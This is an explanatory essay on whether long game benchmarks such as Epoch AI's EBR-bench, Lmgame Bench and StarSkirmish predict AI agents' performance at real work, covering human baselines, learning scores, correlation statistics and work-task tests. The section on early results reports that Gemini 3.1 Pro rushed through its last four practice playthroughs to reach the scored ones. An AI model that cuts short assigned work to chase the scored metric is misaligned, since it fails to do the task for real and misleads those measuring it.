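Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test how well an agent learns an unfamiliar task from scratch, which a new employee has to do and a player of Pokémon Red mostly doesn't. Under the current rules, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the first five days of the board game's campaign ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the agent's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two. The agent has to find out for itself what the objectives are.

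The agent has the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a place for notes, and the harness compacts its history several times per playthrough. There is little useful advice online about playing this version well, so memorisation is much less of a worry than in Pokémon.

Epoch AI also collected a human baseline, which most Pokémon results lack. In July and August 2026, 15 people played under conditions as close to the agents' as possible, with the same information and a text interface to the same game engine. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and up to 50% more for a high score. Two dropped out. The highest human score so far is 21. The players came from the creators' networks and were paid to do well, so they were probably more motivated than average.

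In early results that Epoch AI reported in July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 30 times without improving, and their scores stayed far below an experienced player's score of 20.

They played too recklessly and used up their decks, which limit how long each day lasts. Epoch AI compared the players by how much damage, called fatigue, they took per round:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
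|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The agents also explored too little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI sorted the decks into 32 types, and each model used its most-used type in between half and all of its practice playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice playthroughs as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted.

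This last mistake is a failure of persistence that a long run of Pokémon wouldn't reveal. Gemini focused on the score and gave up practice that might have raised it, much like a trainee who skips the end of a course to start work sooner.

An experienced player's tactical and strategic advice helped the agents less than one might expect. When Epoch AI gave it to them, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. An employer might conclude that such an agent needs exact instructions because general advice in a handbook won't be enough.

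### Later gains, and a banned card

To measure learning more carefully, Epoch AI began running some agents with only two playthroughs, both of which counted. The learning score is

*L* = *S*₁₀ − *S*₂

where *S*₁₀ is the agent's score with ten playthroughs and *S*₂ its score with two. Both are the better of two results, so an agent can't get a high *L* merely by having more chances to be lucky.

At the time of an outside audit in July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models had completed two to three more. Opus 5.5 gained more from its own practice than the July models had gained from an expert's advice, but it is a much newer model and the conditions weren't identical.

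A gain of five objectives is probably real. If an agent's score typically varies by three objectives from one run to another, and Epoch AI averages five runs in each condition, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.9 objectives. Luck would rarely produce a gain of five, but could easily produce a gain of two. However, five is the largest gain among several models and settings, so the same model might gain somewhat less in a repeat.

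The timing of compaction can affect a model's score about as much as practice does. Epoch AI tried compacting each model's history either at 250,000 tokens or near the limit of its context window. Compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points (2.8 of 21 objectives) and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points (2.5 objectives). An agent that seems unable to learn may therefore be using a harness that doesn't suit it.

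GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores are harder to interpret because they relied on an overpowered card that let it bypass much of the game, including the careful management of fatigue. Earlier models had played the same card without recognizing how powerful it was. The best player in the human baseline also used it, and Epoch AI calls this approach legitimate.

Finding the card was an achievement, and an employee who found such a shortcut would deserve praise, but it is weak evidence of whether Astra could learn the rest of the game. Most jobs don't have one trick that makes the other skills unnecessary, so a forecast based on those perfect scores would be too optimistic. Epoch AI banned the card in September and re-ran several models. Models other than Astra didn't score significantly worse without it, so their older results are probably still comparable.

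Epoch AI paid Generality Labs, an auditing organisation, to review the benchmark in July. The auditors found no particular flaws in it as a game. They were more critical of it as a test of learning, and wrote that it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the harness kept the models from doing their best. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in August.

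They suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it thinks a model should be able to keep good notes and cope with compaction. It also declined to give agents many more playthroughs, because 18 had cost much more than 10 but helped little more.

Epoch AI's choice is right for comparing what models can do unaided, but an employer could require the agent to tidy its notes every evening. Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn, so its scores may understate how fast a well-managed agent would learn a job.

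### Eight models and 20 benchmarks

To judge whether games predict performance elsewhere, researchers can start by comparing how models rank in both. Hu, Huo and colleagues, in *Lmgame Bench*, tested models on six games, including Tetris, Sokoban and Super Mario Bros. They then compared the rankings of eight models on 20 benchmarks and found that game rankings correlated highly with rankings in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

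They also tried to express each game's ranking as a weighted sum of rankings on other benchmarks. The weights linked Sokoban, Tetris and the number puzzle 2048 to mathematics and coding, the courtroom game Ace Attorney to language, and Super Mario Bros and Candy Crush to physics.

Some of these links make sense, but the one between physics and Candy Crush does not, because matching sweets requires no physics. With only eight models, a formula with several adjustable weights can fit almost any ranking by chance. Memorization may also have affected the Ace Attorney results. Models whose answers were closer to the game's script did better, and this relationship weakened when the researchers changed the names and rewrote the background.

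Even a strong correlation is uncertain with eight models. If the correlation between a game and a coding test were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.96. Also, 20 benchmarks make 190 pairs, and if none of them were related, about nine would still pass the usual significance test by chance.

The high correlations in the study are unlikely to be mostly luck, but differences in general ability explain them more simply than a special link between games and coding does. The eight models ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stronger models in such a group have usually had more computing power, better data or better training, so they tend to do better at everything. Similarly, if you ranked eight children aged six to thirteen by height and by vocabulary, the rankings would agree closely because both increase with age.

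A partial correlation removes the effect of such a shared cause. Let *x* be the correlation between game scores and success at work, *y* the correlation between game scores and general ability, and *z* the correlation between success at work and general ability. The partial correlation is

(*x* − *yz*) / √((1 − *y*²)(1 − *z*²)).

Suppose game scores and work scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. General ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.81 between game and work scores. An observed correlation of 0.85 would look impressive, but the partial correlation, which controls for general ability, would be only 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. With eight models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the game scores might be strongly linked to work scores beyond the effect of general ability, or not linked at all.

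If game scores and work performance correlate only because both depend on general ability, game scores can still help predict work performance. An employer who knows only that one model beats another at Tetris can sensibly guess that it will also be better at accounting. But the employer could make the same guess from any other benchmark, and most cost less to run than a month of Pokémon. A long game is worth the extra expense only if it adds information that the cheaper benchmarks don't.

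Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on Sokoban and Tetris, rewarding it for progress. It then did better at other games and at planning and spatial tasks such as Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Because the researchers changed only the training, a difference in general ability between models can't explain the improvement.

The trained model beat the untrained one on a version of Blocksworld with either answer format, so its advantage there didn't come only from learning to lay out its answers better. Format still mattered, since asking for written-out reasoning changed the scores a good deal even before any training.

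Skills also carried over in the other direction, since training the model on school mathematics problems instead made it better at Tetris. This is good evidence that different kinds of short puzzles share some skills, at least in a small model. But a month-long project is much less like Sokoban than Blocksworld is. The experiment also shows that practising a game can improve a model, but a forecast depends on whether a model's game score predicts how well it will do at work.

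### Comparing models of equal general ability

Another check is to compare EBR-bench scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Epoch AI publishes a chart of this comparison, with a line showing the EBR-bench score predicted from the ECI. A model above the line plays Earthborne Rangers better than expected from its general ability.

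If the game measures something that matters at work and that the ECI misses, models that do better in the game than the ECI predicts should also do better at work than it predicts. If they don't, an employer could use the ECI and ignore the game. The same check would work for Pokémon or Slay the Spire.

A model's position above the line on the chart may reflect a scoring change or a single discovery. Until late July, Epoch AI scored a model by the average of its last playthroughs, and since then it has used the better of the last two. If scores have a standard deviation of three objectives, the better of two is on average about 1.7 objectives higher than their mean, which could lift a newer model above the line. A model that exploited the now-banned card would also be far above the line because of that one discovery.

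The strongest models of October 2026 have nearly the same general ability. In an October newsletter, Mantell and Stewart give scores on the ECI, an index of general ability, of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. General ability, as the index measures it, can't explain large differences among these five models.

The StarCraft contest did find large differences. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the game, and repeated this five times. Astra's programs won the most games against programs written by people, and GPT-6.1 Sol's came second. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Argon followed, nearly tied at 37 to 39 out of 100. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents, and testing against hard cases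 is also a sensible habit at work.

Astra and Fable 5.1 roughly tied for first place when Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. Astra should have won if its advantage at StarCraft carried over to real tasks. This is only one pair of models, and Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design, which has little to do with StarCraft. Still, the comparison gives no sign that StarCraft results help predict success at work once the ECI is taken into account.

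### The same models at Epoch AI's own work

Mantell and Stewart describe that test, in which Epoch AI had six models each attempt 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

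Fable 5.1 and Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 had many examples to learn from when it designed a graphic in Epoch AI's style, but it crammed in too much information, while a designer produced a clean, simple chart.

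A score of 65% can make the models look closer to doing the job than they are. If a report had to meet ten independent requirements and an agent met each 65% of the time, about 1% of its reports would meet all ten. At 95% per requirement, 60% would. An agent can therefore improve steadily for a long time before it suddenly becomes much more useful without supervision. In most games the player can win despite many small errors, so an agent's record of completed games overstates how often it would deliver work that needs no correction.

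The contrast with games is striking for several models:

| Model | In games | At work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Wins 98% of runs of Slay the Spire at base difficulty | Meets 65% of Epoch AI's requirements, with every task needing revision |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots | Completes about 16% of freelance projects to a professional standard |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stuck for months near the end of Pokémon Red | Programmed a mostly playable game that might take a person weeks |

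Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best agent when the test began, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The 240 projects take a person 28.9 hours on average, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and half of them take 11.5 hours or less. People need about 26 hours to finish Pokémon Red, the game FireRed remade. Fable 5 therefore finished a game longer than most of these projects but failed about five in six of them, so the length of the work can't be the main obstacle.

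These freelance projects are also easier than ordinary jobs in one respect, because Scale AI left out work that requires direct contact with a client or judgement over a long period. An agent that reaches 100% might still be unable to deal with a client like Anna.

Opus 4.6 shows the opposite contrast. It spent months in Victory Road, but what it could program surprised the METR researcher, so its play would have led people to underestimate its programming. Opus 4.5 had shown a similar gap.

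The table suggests that success in a famous game is a poor guide to real work, but the comparison isn't controlled. The tasks differ in length, subject, tools and grading, so nobody can tell which difference caused the gap. Fable 5 might fail freelance projects because it is bad at video editing and 3D modelling, even if its persistence carries over perfectly.

Much of the apparent gap between play and work may come from comparing an easy game with a demanding job. Epoch AI's employees are experts at their jobs, so it is fairer to compare Astra with expert players, who still win far more often than it does at Slay the Spire's hardest difficulty.

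Hong and colleagues also removed a task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing easy tasks is a sensible way to keep a test useful, but the remaining tasks are by design ones that models can't yet do. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a small difference between models would mean very little.

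One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes another test of work, which OpenAI released in 2025. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks of four to seven hours. Other experts, who didn't know which answers came from AI, judged the human answers only narrowly better. Comparing those results with Gemini's slow progress through Pokémon would have suggested that games understate AI ability.

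More recent tests by Epoch AI are less favourable to the models. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence that it can't. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six newer models met the standard for an employee. Two of them had the highest ECI scores of all, so a top score for general ability doesn't guarantee acceptable work either.

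### A direct test of whether games predict work

A proper study would run the same models several times through a long game and a set of real tasks, changing the harness as little as possible between the two. People who would use the work would grade it. The researchers would then check whether game scores improve a forecast of those grades that already uses the ECI.

None of the comparisons above does all this. Hu and colleagues compared games with other benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues tested real work without a game. A study would also need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and nearly 200 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.2. Few companies make models that can finish a long game, so researchers would have to include weaker models and use a game in which partial progress counts.

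Researchers could also test persistence more directly by planting the same kind of error in a game and in a work task, such as a false entry in the agent's notes, and measuring how many steps each model takes to find it. If the models that recover fastest in the game also recover fastest at work, that would be much better evidence that persistence carries over than a finished game is. Each trial could start close to the error, so it wouldn't take weeks.

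An employer who needs an answer sooner can try the agent on the actual work. Epoch AI proposed choosing tasks that people in a job do regularly and periodically testing AI on them. When its researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, the agents failed every task. An expert has to grade such a trial, and the results may not apply to anyone else's job, but the trial includes the unclear requests and hidden faults that a game leaves out.
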